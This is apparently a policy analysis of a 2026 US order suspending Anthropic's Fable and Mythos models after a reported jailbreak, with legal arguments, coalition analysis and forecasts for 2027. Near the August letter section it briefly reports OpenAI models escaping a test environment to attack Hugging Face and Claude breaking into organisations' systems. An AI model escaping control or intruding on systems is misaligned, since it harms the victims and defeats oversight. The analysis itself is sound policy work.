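Anthropic has published more evidence about the jailbreak. It reported that in its own tests, several less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could match what Amazon's researchers had got from Fable. The company also shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, the disclosure specialist who had helped renegotiate the controls on hacking tools. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

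Officials could have had good reason to worry even if this jailbreak was minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic predicted that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. It has also said that Mythos finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. If Amazon needed only two days to find a small gap in the safeguards, a cautious official might not want to wait for someone to find a bigger one. Anthropic answered that it monitored Fable closely and could shut down an attack quickly.

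Lutnick may have restricted Mythos as well as Fable because of a dispute over which organisations had access to Mythos. A jailbreak of Fable doesn't explain the restriction on Mythos, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and went only to selected partners. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. According to *Washington Post* reporting summarised by Herrera and Nolan, one was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China, and the National Security Agency was pressing for export controls before Fable came out. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked.

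Freifeld reported that Lutnick gave yet another reason in his letter, warning of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said the government assessed models through CAISI, the federal body that tests them. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong.

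Amazon's reasons for going to the government are also unclear. An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often sought the company's advice on security risks. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) could not establish whether the White House had asked for the tests. Amazon began with ordinary vulnerability disclosure by telling Anthropic, which could fix the problem. But Jassy told officials within two days of Fable's release, before Anthropic had a fix. Critics of early reporting under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act had worried about leaks and spying, but here the government had the product taken off the market.

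### Was access to Fable an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company privately that it needs a licence. The department doesn't have to publish a draft rule or ask for comments first. It has often sent such letters to chip companies about sales to China, but those usually concern particular customers or uses. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, a letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

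Suppose a French engineer living in Boston asks Fable to check some code. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving her controlled technology counts as exporting it to France. The legal question is whether Anthropic gives her any technology when it sends her Fable's answer.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds the government's case at least plausible. The model's weights fit the rules most easily, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. But the engineer never receives the weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers. Some of Fable's answers might also count as controlled technology, since the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. On that theory, Commerce could restrict instructions for an attack, but to restrict all of Fable's answers, it would have to show that Anthropic's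 safeguards couldn't block the dangerous ones.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to technology was not a "release" of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The deemed export rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reverse-engineer the source code from it. The government could reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained about this. But if the chance of reverse engineering doesn't make object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make Fable's answers one.

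The legal provisions Lutnick cited were also an odd fit for the order. One concerned military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, yet the order applied equally to people from France or Canada. Lutnick could argue that someone in an allied country might pass on access, but that reasoning would justify banning almost any export to anyone. Another provision allows interim controls on emerging technology. Four House members, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the same section of the law (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). One of them was Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-author of the Great American AI Act. Kessler later said that an "is informed" letter didn't require an interagency review.

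In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. The bill weakens the government's case because it suggests Congress may not have thought existing law covered remote access, though a bill can also clarify a power that already exists. Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who wanted Congress to build a federal auditing system, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

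A narrower order covering only the weights would have been much easier to defend in court. But it would have kept some of Anthropic's foreign researchers away from the model, perhaps including people needed to fix the safeguards, and would not have stopped outsiders from using a jailbreak. Lutnick therefore had to rely on the weakest part of his legal case to address the reported danger.

Anthropic had chosen to negotiate, but Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued the government on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, leaving a court little reason to rule on them. In July Kessler told Congress that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary scheme.

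### The practitioners' letter

On 14 June Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, and other practitioners published their open letter at freefable.org. It had more than 40 signatures that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, and more than 80 when Freifeld reported on it the next day. SC Media later counted 126.

The employers of the best-known signers give some idea of their interests.

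| Connection | Signers |
|---|---|
| Run, founded or work for companies that sell security products or advice | Stamos (Corridor); Joe Levy, Ross McKerchar and John Peterson (Sophos); Feross Aboukhadijeh and Andrew Becherer (Socket); Anthony Bettini (VulnCheck); Chris Wysopal (Veracode); Katie Moussouris (Luta Security); Rachel Tobac (SocialProof Security) |
| Work on security at other software companies | Sandra McLeod (Zoom); Bryan Payne (Adobe) |
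| Works for a leading model developer | Abhishek Arya (Google) |
| Took part in earlier encryption disputes | Phil Zimmermann, Jon Callas, Bruce Schneier, Kevin Bankston |
| Other | Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency; the computer scientist Paul Vixie |

Ten of these 19 people have ties to security companies. That proportion may not hold for the full list, because journalists tend to name people their readers have heard of. It is also unclear what those ten stood to gain. When Anthropic shut Fable down, security companies that used it lost a tool, but those that sell their own software for finding flaws faced less competition. Veracode sells such software, so its co-founder, Wysopal, may have signed against his company's interests.

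Google, Arya's employer, had mixed interests too. It competes with Anthropic and might benefit if customers had to switch, but it was also a Glasswing partner.

The letter's signers include four veterans of the encryption disputes, too few to show that loyalties from the 1990s coalition explain the letter. Callas worked with Zimmermann on PGP, while Bankston came later and co-wrote the 2015 history of the disputes. Most of the other prominent signers have more obvious reasons to care about a tool for finding flaws.

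The signers disagreed about AI regulation in general but agreed on four conditions for any rules the country did adopt. The government should base the rules on scientific evidence, adopt them through a democratic process, enforce them fairly and transparently, and restrict AI only as far as public safety requires. The first three conditions mostly concern how officials make and apply rules, which helps explain why people with opposite views on regulation could sign. The fourth would limit how strict the rules could be, but someone who wants all powerful models to be licensed could argue that public safety requires it.

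Lutnick's order did badly by these standards. He sent it privately to one company, gave no technical evidence for it, and restricted Americans' access in practice. His best defence would be that an emergency leaves no time for a democratic process. That could excuse the first few days, but not the lack of a public explanation afterwards.

The signers also argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but not "uniquely good", and that the government had taken the best models away from defenders. Zack Korman, co-founder of the AI security company Embroidery, told SC Media that the letter's statements "contradict each other". If other models are about as good, banning these two does little to stop attackers but also does little harm to defenders.

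The claims are compatible if other models could match Fable on the kind of task Amazon had reported, but Fable was still better for a full day's work. But attackers can also use a better tool, so the signers needed to show that defenders gained more from Fable's advantage than attackers did. Stamos told Axios that only the restricted Mythos models, not Fable, could carry out fully autonomous attacks. This is a good argument for restoring Fable, but a weaker one for Mythos, which the signers also wanted back. Korman added that most defenders would still have no access to Mythos even if the signers won, because Anthropic chose who could use it.

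Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who opposed the order, instead accused some signers of playing down Mythos's hacking abilities after they had earlier described it as a threat. They may have honestly changed their minds, but they did so at a convenient time for their argument.

### Safeguards, speech and delay

AI Village agreed with Lutnick that determined attackers can get around safeguards. It has run two public events at the DEF CON hacking conference to demonstrate such weaknesses, one with the Defense Department. It concluded that no developer could meet a standard of perfect resistance, and pointed out that many open-source developers who rely on AI to fix flaws are not US citizens. The argument is awkward for Anthropic because, if safeguards can't be relied on for long, Fable's good safeguards are less reassuring and the case for releasing it depends more on how much it helps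 defenders.

EFF argued that the order threatened free speech. It compared the controls with those on encryption software and repeated the principle from the *Bernstein* case that code is speech. The comparison is imperfect because Bernstein wanted to publish his own code, whereas Anthropic keeps Fable's weights secret and sells access to its answers. The principle would apply more directly to a company that wanted to publish a model's weights, though the *Bernstein* ruling covered only source code. EFF could argue instead that users have a right to receive Fable's answers, but courts would have to decide how far that right goes.

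The judges' objection to vague licensing powers fits the June order better. Lutnick explained in his letter how to apply for a licence, but the requirement would last "until further notice", and six days later the four House members were still asking what Anthropic had to do to get it lifted. The objection would still have force if a court decided that a hosted model was a service and not speech.

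Schneier thought Fable was dangerous but the order was pointless. In Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic "Fable" Saga Proves* (2026), he argued that creative AI systems will find ways around rules their users forgot to mention, and that nobody has a foolproof way to prevent this. But a model's power also depends on its harness, the ordinary software that gives it tools and controls how it is used. With a better harness, a company in Prague had used a much smaller and cheaper model to match the few hacking abilities of Mythos that outsiders could verify. Schneier expected other leading models to be at most a few months behind Anthropic's, and open-source models to be less than a year behind.

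He therefore saw a ban as a short delay that would be useful only if countries used it to agree on what to do, which he didn't think they could. He preferred public funding for open models and harnesses. He has little sympathy for the developers either. By August, he and Nathan Sanders were proposing that the United States nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if investors rejected them (Schneier on Security, *Essays*, 2026).

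### Does the encryption comparison work?

Unlike PGP, Fable ran on its developer's servers, and Anthropic switched it off less than five hours after receiving Lutnick's letter. The order was far more effective at withdrawing a single product than the encryption controls had been.

An attacker who lost access to Fable could download Kimi K2.7 instead, so the order barely limited what attackers could do on the tasks in Amazon's report. It could have delayed them for a while on harder tasks, at which Mythos was better than its rivals.

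How long an export ban would delay attackers depends on Anthropic's lead over its competitors. If they were six months behind, even a permanent ban would cause a delay of only about six months, and better harnesses could shorten that. The encryption controls had also caused a delay, but it lasted years rather than months.

A delay is most useful if defenders can use the model in the meantime and attackers can't. Project Glasswing was based on this idea, and its partners were supposed to find and repair flaws before similar models became widely available. But from 12 to 26 June the order also cut off those partners' access to Mythos, though they were among the people best placed to use the two-week delay.

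The order also applied to the kind of developer that is easiest to control. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that open-weight models have so far avoided export restrictions because nobody can contain them once they are public. Harvard Law Review adds that the rules exempt widely disseminated software, and that even Anthropic might have been able to use this exemption. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by publishing its weights, but the government would then be unable to withdraw the model if it turned out to be dangerous.

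As with the encryption controls, a rule aimed at foreigners also harmed Americans. HSF Kramer, a law firm, noticed that Anthropic had changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If there is another such order, Anthropic might therefore be able to block only foreigners, and American practitioners could keep using a model that their foreign colleagues had lost.

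### The same position for different reasons

Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, because the order took its newest products off the market when it had recently raised $65 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public. It still said in its 12 June statement that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Amodei had called for a similar power a few days earlier. Anthropic's requirements for the process are close to the signers' conditions for regulation, but some signers didn't want AI regulation at all and might well oppose a law giving the government that power.

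Anthropic also conceded more than the signers had asked it to. In late June it promised the government early access to its most capable models and quick reports of serious jailbreaks. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would score how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. Practitioners have used such a scale for ordinary vulnerabilities for years, and this one might have helped in June, when the two sides had no agreed measure of how serious Amazon's finding was. Anthropic also started a HackerOne programme for researchers to report jailbreaks. It negotiated these voluntary commitments with officials, whereas the signers had wanted a democratic process.

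On 26 June, Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos, while Fable stayed unavailable to everyone else. This exemption could have divided the signers according to their motives for signing, but he withdrew the whole order four days later, which left little time for a split to appear.

The letter can't show how common its position is among security practitioners. The signers were self-selected, and the organisers didn't invite supporters of the order to sign. The absence of an equivalent letter in favour of the order doesn't mean it had no supporters. Intelligence officials who wanted the controls could press for them inside the government, and the five or more companies that contacted the administration did so privately. It is unclear whether the companies wanted Fable withdrawn, fixed or only investigated.

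Model developers did not act as a group either. Amazon, which also trains models, had raised the alarm. OpenAI's Sam Altman said nothing publicly about the dispute in its first week, when Anthropic, his main rival, had lost its best products. By late June, according to reports cited by HSF Kramer, the administration had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages too, starting with a small group of approved organisations.

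## Predicting which groups will ally on which rule

Anthropic and security practitioners took the same side in June 2026, but they could easily oppose each other over liability or a research safe harbour. A simple rule can predict when this will happen. It gives each group a score of +1, 0 or −1 on three questions about how a proposed law compares with existing law: whether the group would save money or pay, whether it would gain information or have to hand it over, and whether it would gain or lose tools or the freedom to test systems. The rule predicts that a group will support the law if its total is positive, oppose it if the total is negative, and split or stay silent if the total is zero.

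Suppose a bill requires developers to report serious incidents to an agency that passes on warnings. A hospital's security chief pays nothing, gains information and keeps her tools, so her total is +1. If the bill also requires hospitals to report, her employer has to pay for the reporting, and her total falls to 0.

Civil society organisations rarely pay or lose tools themselves, so their scores depend on the people they speak for. Digital-rights groups speak for people who publish and test software, AI safety groups for the possible victims of a catastrophe, and consumer, labour and child-safety groups for the people AI already harms. An organisation chooses whom to speak for, so its scores partly reflect its principles.

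In the table, "support" and "oppose" mean that at least two-thirds of the organisations taking a public position will be on that side. The percentages are judgements about how likely each prediction is to be right.

| Type of rule | Security practitioners | Developers | Deployers | Digital-rights groups | AI safety groups | Consumer, labour and child-safety groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release approval | Oppose, 60% | Oppose, 70% | Oppose, 55% | Oppose, 70% | Support, 90% | Support, 75% |
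| Export control on a hosted model | Oppose, 85% | Oppose, 75% | Oppose, 75% | Oppose, 85% | Split, 50% | Silent, 80% |
| Published safety plans | Support, 65% | Split, 55% | Support, 60% | Support, 60% | Support, 95% | Support, 80% |
| Confidential incident reports by developers | Support, 75% | Split, 60% | Support, 65% | Support, 60% | Support, 95% | Support, 80% |
| Developer liability to outsiders | Split, 60% | Oppose, 70% | Support, 65% | Split, 60% | Support, 85% | Support, 95% |
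| Legal protection for researchers | Support, 95% | Split, 60% | Silent, 65% | Support, 95% | Support, 80% | Support, 60% |

### How the rule does on past cases

The rule is based on five disputes: encryption exports, the 2013 controls on hacking tools, UCITA, the EU's 24-hour deadline for reporting flaws, and the June 2026 order. It should therefore fit them, but it can't explain why Amazon took its jailbreak of Fable to the White House.

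Cases that played no part in forming the rule are a better check, though a weak one, since their outcomes were already known.

| Case | Prediction rule | Who pays for failures | Professional experience | Commercial interest | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's breach law, 2002 | Right on financial companies and privacy groups | Right on the companies | No clear prediction | Right on the companies | Right on privacy groups |
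| SB 1047, 2024 | Wrong on Musk's xAI and, in the end, Anthropic | Wrong on the same two | Right on employees who disagreed with their employers | Wrong on the same two | Could explain those two, but not OpenAI |
| Copyright exemption for AI research, 2024 | Right on practitioners | No clear prediction | Right on practitioners | Right on bug-bounty firms | Could explain the academics |
| Illinois liability shield, 2026 | Right on OpenAI at first, wrong on Anthropic | The same | No clear prediction | The same | Could explain Anthropic |
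| Illinois audits, 2026 | Right on trade associations, wrong on OpenAI and Anthropic | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Right on trade associations, wrong on the two companies | Could explain Anthropic |

Explaining positions by principle produces few clear errors because one can usually find a principle to fit a position afterwards. The prediction rule does badly on developers, getting right only four of the nine positions that individual developers took on SB 1047, the liability shield and the audits. That count includes only OpenAI's first position on the shield, and the rule also fails to predict its later reversal. It is hard to distinguish Anthropic from OpenAI using a rule about costs.

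Adding reputation to the score would correct most of these wrong predictions, but reputation is too vague to predict much. A cruder rule, that Anthropic will accept stricter law than OpenAI, would have been right about SB 1047, the shield and the Massachusetts safety bill. That rule also relies on hindsight, and it doesn't cover Google or Meta.

### The August 2026 letter

On 27 August 2026, more than 100 companies published OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. They warned that attacks using AI would become far more widespread within months. The signers included Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. The Irish Times also named the security vendor CrowdStrike and the card companies Visa and Mastercard, so developers, security vendors and large deployers all supported the call.

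The signers wanted every organisation to fix its worst weaknesses as urgently as if it were already under attack. Security vendors would help hospitals and water companies install AI defences, and AI companies would provide access to models, training and "significant funding". Governments would pay for defence at essential services that couldn't afford it and let more defenders use restricted models. The letter includes no sums or deadlines. The request came at an awkward time in the United States, where the government had cut about a third of the staff of its cybersecurity agency, CISA, the year before, according to *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026).

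The prediction rule easily explains this alliance, because vendors and developers would gain customers, large deployers would gain tools and warnings, and taxpayers would pay much of the cost. But the alliance is a weak test of the rule, since almost any group of companies will support more spending on their products.

The signers' omissions are more informative. They didn't ask for any of the six types of rule. They called for "authorized testing", which lets a system's owner refuse and so doesn't help researchers without permission. They also didn't discuss who should pay when a developer's own model attacks someone, although this had just happened. In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, taking more than 17,000 actions. This was probably the attack that Hugging Face's responders were analysing when the safeguards on commercial models blocked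 them. Anthropic then checked its own models and found that Claude had broken into three organisations' systems.

News reports named only companies as signers of the letter. OpenAI invited other organisations to join, subject to approval, but apparently did not invite individuals, who had signed the June petition over Fable. Independent researchers therefore had no obvious way to sign the letter or add a request for a safe harbour.

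*Security Leaders Discuss OpenAI’s Call for Collaboration on Cyber Defense* (Alger, 2026) collected comments from seven people at security and data-protection companies, some of whom noticed what the call left out. John Gallagher of Viakoo thought the signers might be trying to shift liability from developers to the organisations about to be attacked, and compared them to an arsonist selling fire extinguishers. Chris Hughes of Noma Security said that many of the signers would profit from higher security spending, and that businesses needed market and regulatory incentives to change. Dana Simberkoff of AvePoint wanted more control over testing powerful AI systems on real infrastructure, including independent review beforehand, mandatory reporting, and a liability model that didn't leave outsiders carrying the risk.

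Seven people chosen by a magazine can't represent the profession, and others in the group mostly welcomed the letter. Still, Gallagher and Hughes were criticising a campaign that could bring their employers business. Their comments suggest that practitioners and developers who agree on spending could quickly disagree about a bill on liability.

### The Paris Call

Governments and developers made a broader agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November 2026. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists the first signers as six governments, ten companies and four civil society bodies. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but also Mistral AI and Hugging Face, which are closely associated with open-weight models. The version published the next day, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government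 of the Netherlands, 2026), also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

The signers agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their safety evaluations in a standard format and to share information about serious incidents. Developers promised to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and to build ways to shut down models "within their control". The last phrase excludes downloaded copies, which may have made it easier for open-weight companies to sign.

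The governments recognised a need to clarify liability for large-scale damage, both to protect victims and to give companies legal certainty. A victim's lawyer could cite this to support compensation, while a developer's lawyer could cite it to support a cap on damages. The governments also promised protection for whistleblowers and for researchers inside AI companies, but not for outsiders who test a model without the company's consent.

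*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign the declaration, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power. None of the four civil society signers is a digital-rights or consumer organisation. Three work on AI safety, and the fourth, Ifri, is a French think tank on international affairs. No specialist security vendor signed either, although the signers made promises about cyber misuse and incident alerts.

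Governments had asked for more when they acted without companies. In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most capable models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The Paris signers did promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. That promise could matter in the EU but requires little in a country without such standards.

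The prediction rule fits the developers that signed, since they gave up little money or control. It doesn't explain why Google and Meta didn't sign, since they would have given up no more than OpenAI did. Both had signed the White House accord in September, so neither objects to all voluntary promises. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts that accord with European regulation. The two companies may have preferred a promise that gave foreign authorities no role.

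### The new Congress

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) gives them 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate. They could pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone is present. On WilmerHale's count, Democrats would need about 34 House Republicans and 12 Republican senators to override a veto.

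In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) argues that only lighter regulation can become law because President Trump might veto anything stricter. But Trump could accept stricter rules for developers in exchange for preemption of state laws. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) think the election won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

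The FRONTIER Act shows what such a standard might contain. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July as a revision of part of their Great American AI Act, with three sponsors from each party (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Large developers would publish safety plans, undergo yearly audits and publish redacted audit reports, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50.

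The bill would preempt state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but not state laws protecting consumers and children. It would still displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that the preemption could survive even if a court struck down the federal duties.

The bill has support from some groups that usually disagree about regulation. *What They're Saying*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, collects praise from people at nine organisations, including Encode and the Foundation for American Innovation, which favours light regulation. Charlie Bullock, who had criticised the earlier draft, called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". None of the nine organisations represents security practitioners. In September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits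 of AI models*, OpenAI backed parts of the bill, its first support for a federal audit requirement. The next day, consumer and AI safety groups wrote to the Senate asking for mandatory audits that left states free to set stricter requirements.

The FRONTIER Act will expire with the current Congress, so its sponsors must start again in January. The recent record isn't encouraging, as 11 AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Supporters of state laws are also well organised. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move towards preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

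### Forecasts for 2027

The forecasts below cover 1 January to 31 December 2027. The alliance forecasts test the prediction rule, while those about laws mainly test the political outlook, because an alliance can form as predicted and still lose.

| Subject | New law or policy | Alliance | What would refute the alliance forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal preemption | A federal law displaces at least part of SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315: 15% | OpenAI and an AI safety group support the same preemption bill, and Public Citizen opposes it: 55% | No bill wins support from both, or Public Citizen doesn't oppose it |
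| Incident reporting | A federal law requires developers to report serious AI incidents: 20% | A security body and an AI safety group both support such a duty: 60% | Security bodies oppose it or say nothing |
| Liability shield | Congress or a state protects developers from victims' claims over catastrophic harm: 5% | A developer or its trade association supports a shield, and a consumer group opposes it: 75% | No developer or trade association supports one, or no consumer group objects |
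| Pre-release approval | A federal law makes the release of leading models depend on government approval: 5% | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all decline to endorse such a bill: 70% | Any of the three endorses one |
| Research safe harbour | A federal law, copyright exemption or charging policy protects good-faith AI research beyond security: 15% | A security body and a digital-rights group both ask for one: 90% | Either group fails to ask |

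For the forecasts about laws, enactment would count against the low probabilities, most strongly against the two at 5%.

Preemption is less likely to pass than incident reporting because Democrats have little reason to displace state laws unless they get strong federal rules in return. The three leading bills of December 2026 would leave stronger state laws in place. Incident reporting has fewer opponents, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws that include it. But it would probably have to pass as part of a larger bill containing provisions that people do oppose.

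A liability shield would need a legislature willing to ignore the criticism OpenAI received in Illinois, which isn't impossible with 50 states. Pre-release approval faces a likely veto and opposition from developers, but Anthropic has said officials should be able to block unsafe releases, so it is less certain which groups would ally on this rule. An emergency power to suspend a model, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, wouldn't count as pre-release approval.

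The next round of decisions on copyright exemptions should end around October 2027, which is a convenient date for checking the prediction about the safe harbour. To win an exemption, researchers would need better evidence than they had in 2024 that copyright law had prevented tests.

One way to score the five alliance forecasts is to take the difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the forecast comes true, 0 if it doesn't), square it, and average the results. If all five come true, the score is about 0.11. Giving every forecast 50% would score 0.25 whatever happened, so a score above 0.25 would mean the prediction rule had done worse than guessing.

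### What could change the pattern

A major attack using AI could change legislators' minds faster than anyone's interests, as the ChoicePoint breach did in 2005. An attack on hospitals might raise the chance of a federal reporting law in the following year from 20% to about 50%, and the chance of pre-release approval from 5% to perhaps 15%. But the attack on Hugging Face didn't produce a federal law, so a merely embarrassing incident probably isn't enough. A worse attack would probably divide practitioners over whether to restrict the strongest models.

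Security vendors' growing dependence on developers could have a slower effect. Digital Watch's *Project Glasswing unites tech firms for AI-driven cyber defence* reports that CrowdStrike and Cisco are partners in the project, in which Anthropic's model found thousands of previously unknown flaws. A vendor that needs a developer's permission to use its best tool has reason to avoid campaigning for developer liability or a safe harbour. If this dependence does influence vendors, those that rely on Anthropic or OpenAI should say less about those subjects than those using open-weight models.

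Congress could also win vendors' support for a bill that preempts state AI laws by adding something they want. The Great American AI Act would have extended the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through fiscal year 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The 2015 law gives companies legal protection when they share information about attacks, so a vendor might accept preemption in return for the extension, even if it had no opinion about AI safety.

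The alliance would be less stable if developers began to compete with security vendors. If a developer sold a service that found and repaired flaws, and kept its strongest model for that service, vendors would lose customers to a supplier they couldn't replace. They might then ask for rules on fair access to models. Security chiefs, though, might be happy to buy the service. Independent researchers would need a safe harbour more, because the company that could close their accounts would also be selling a competing service.
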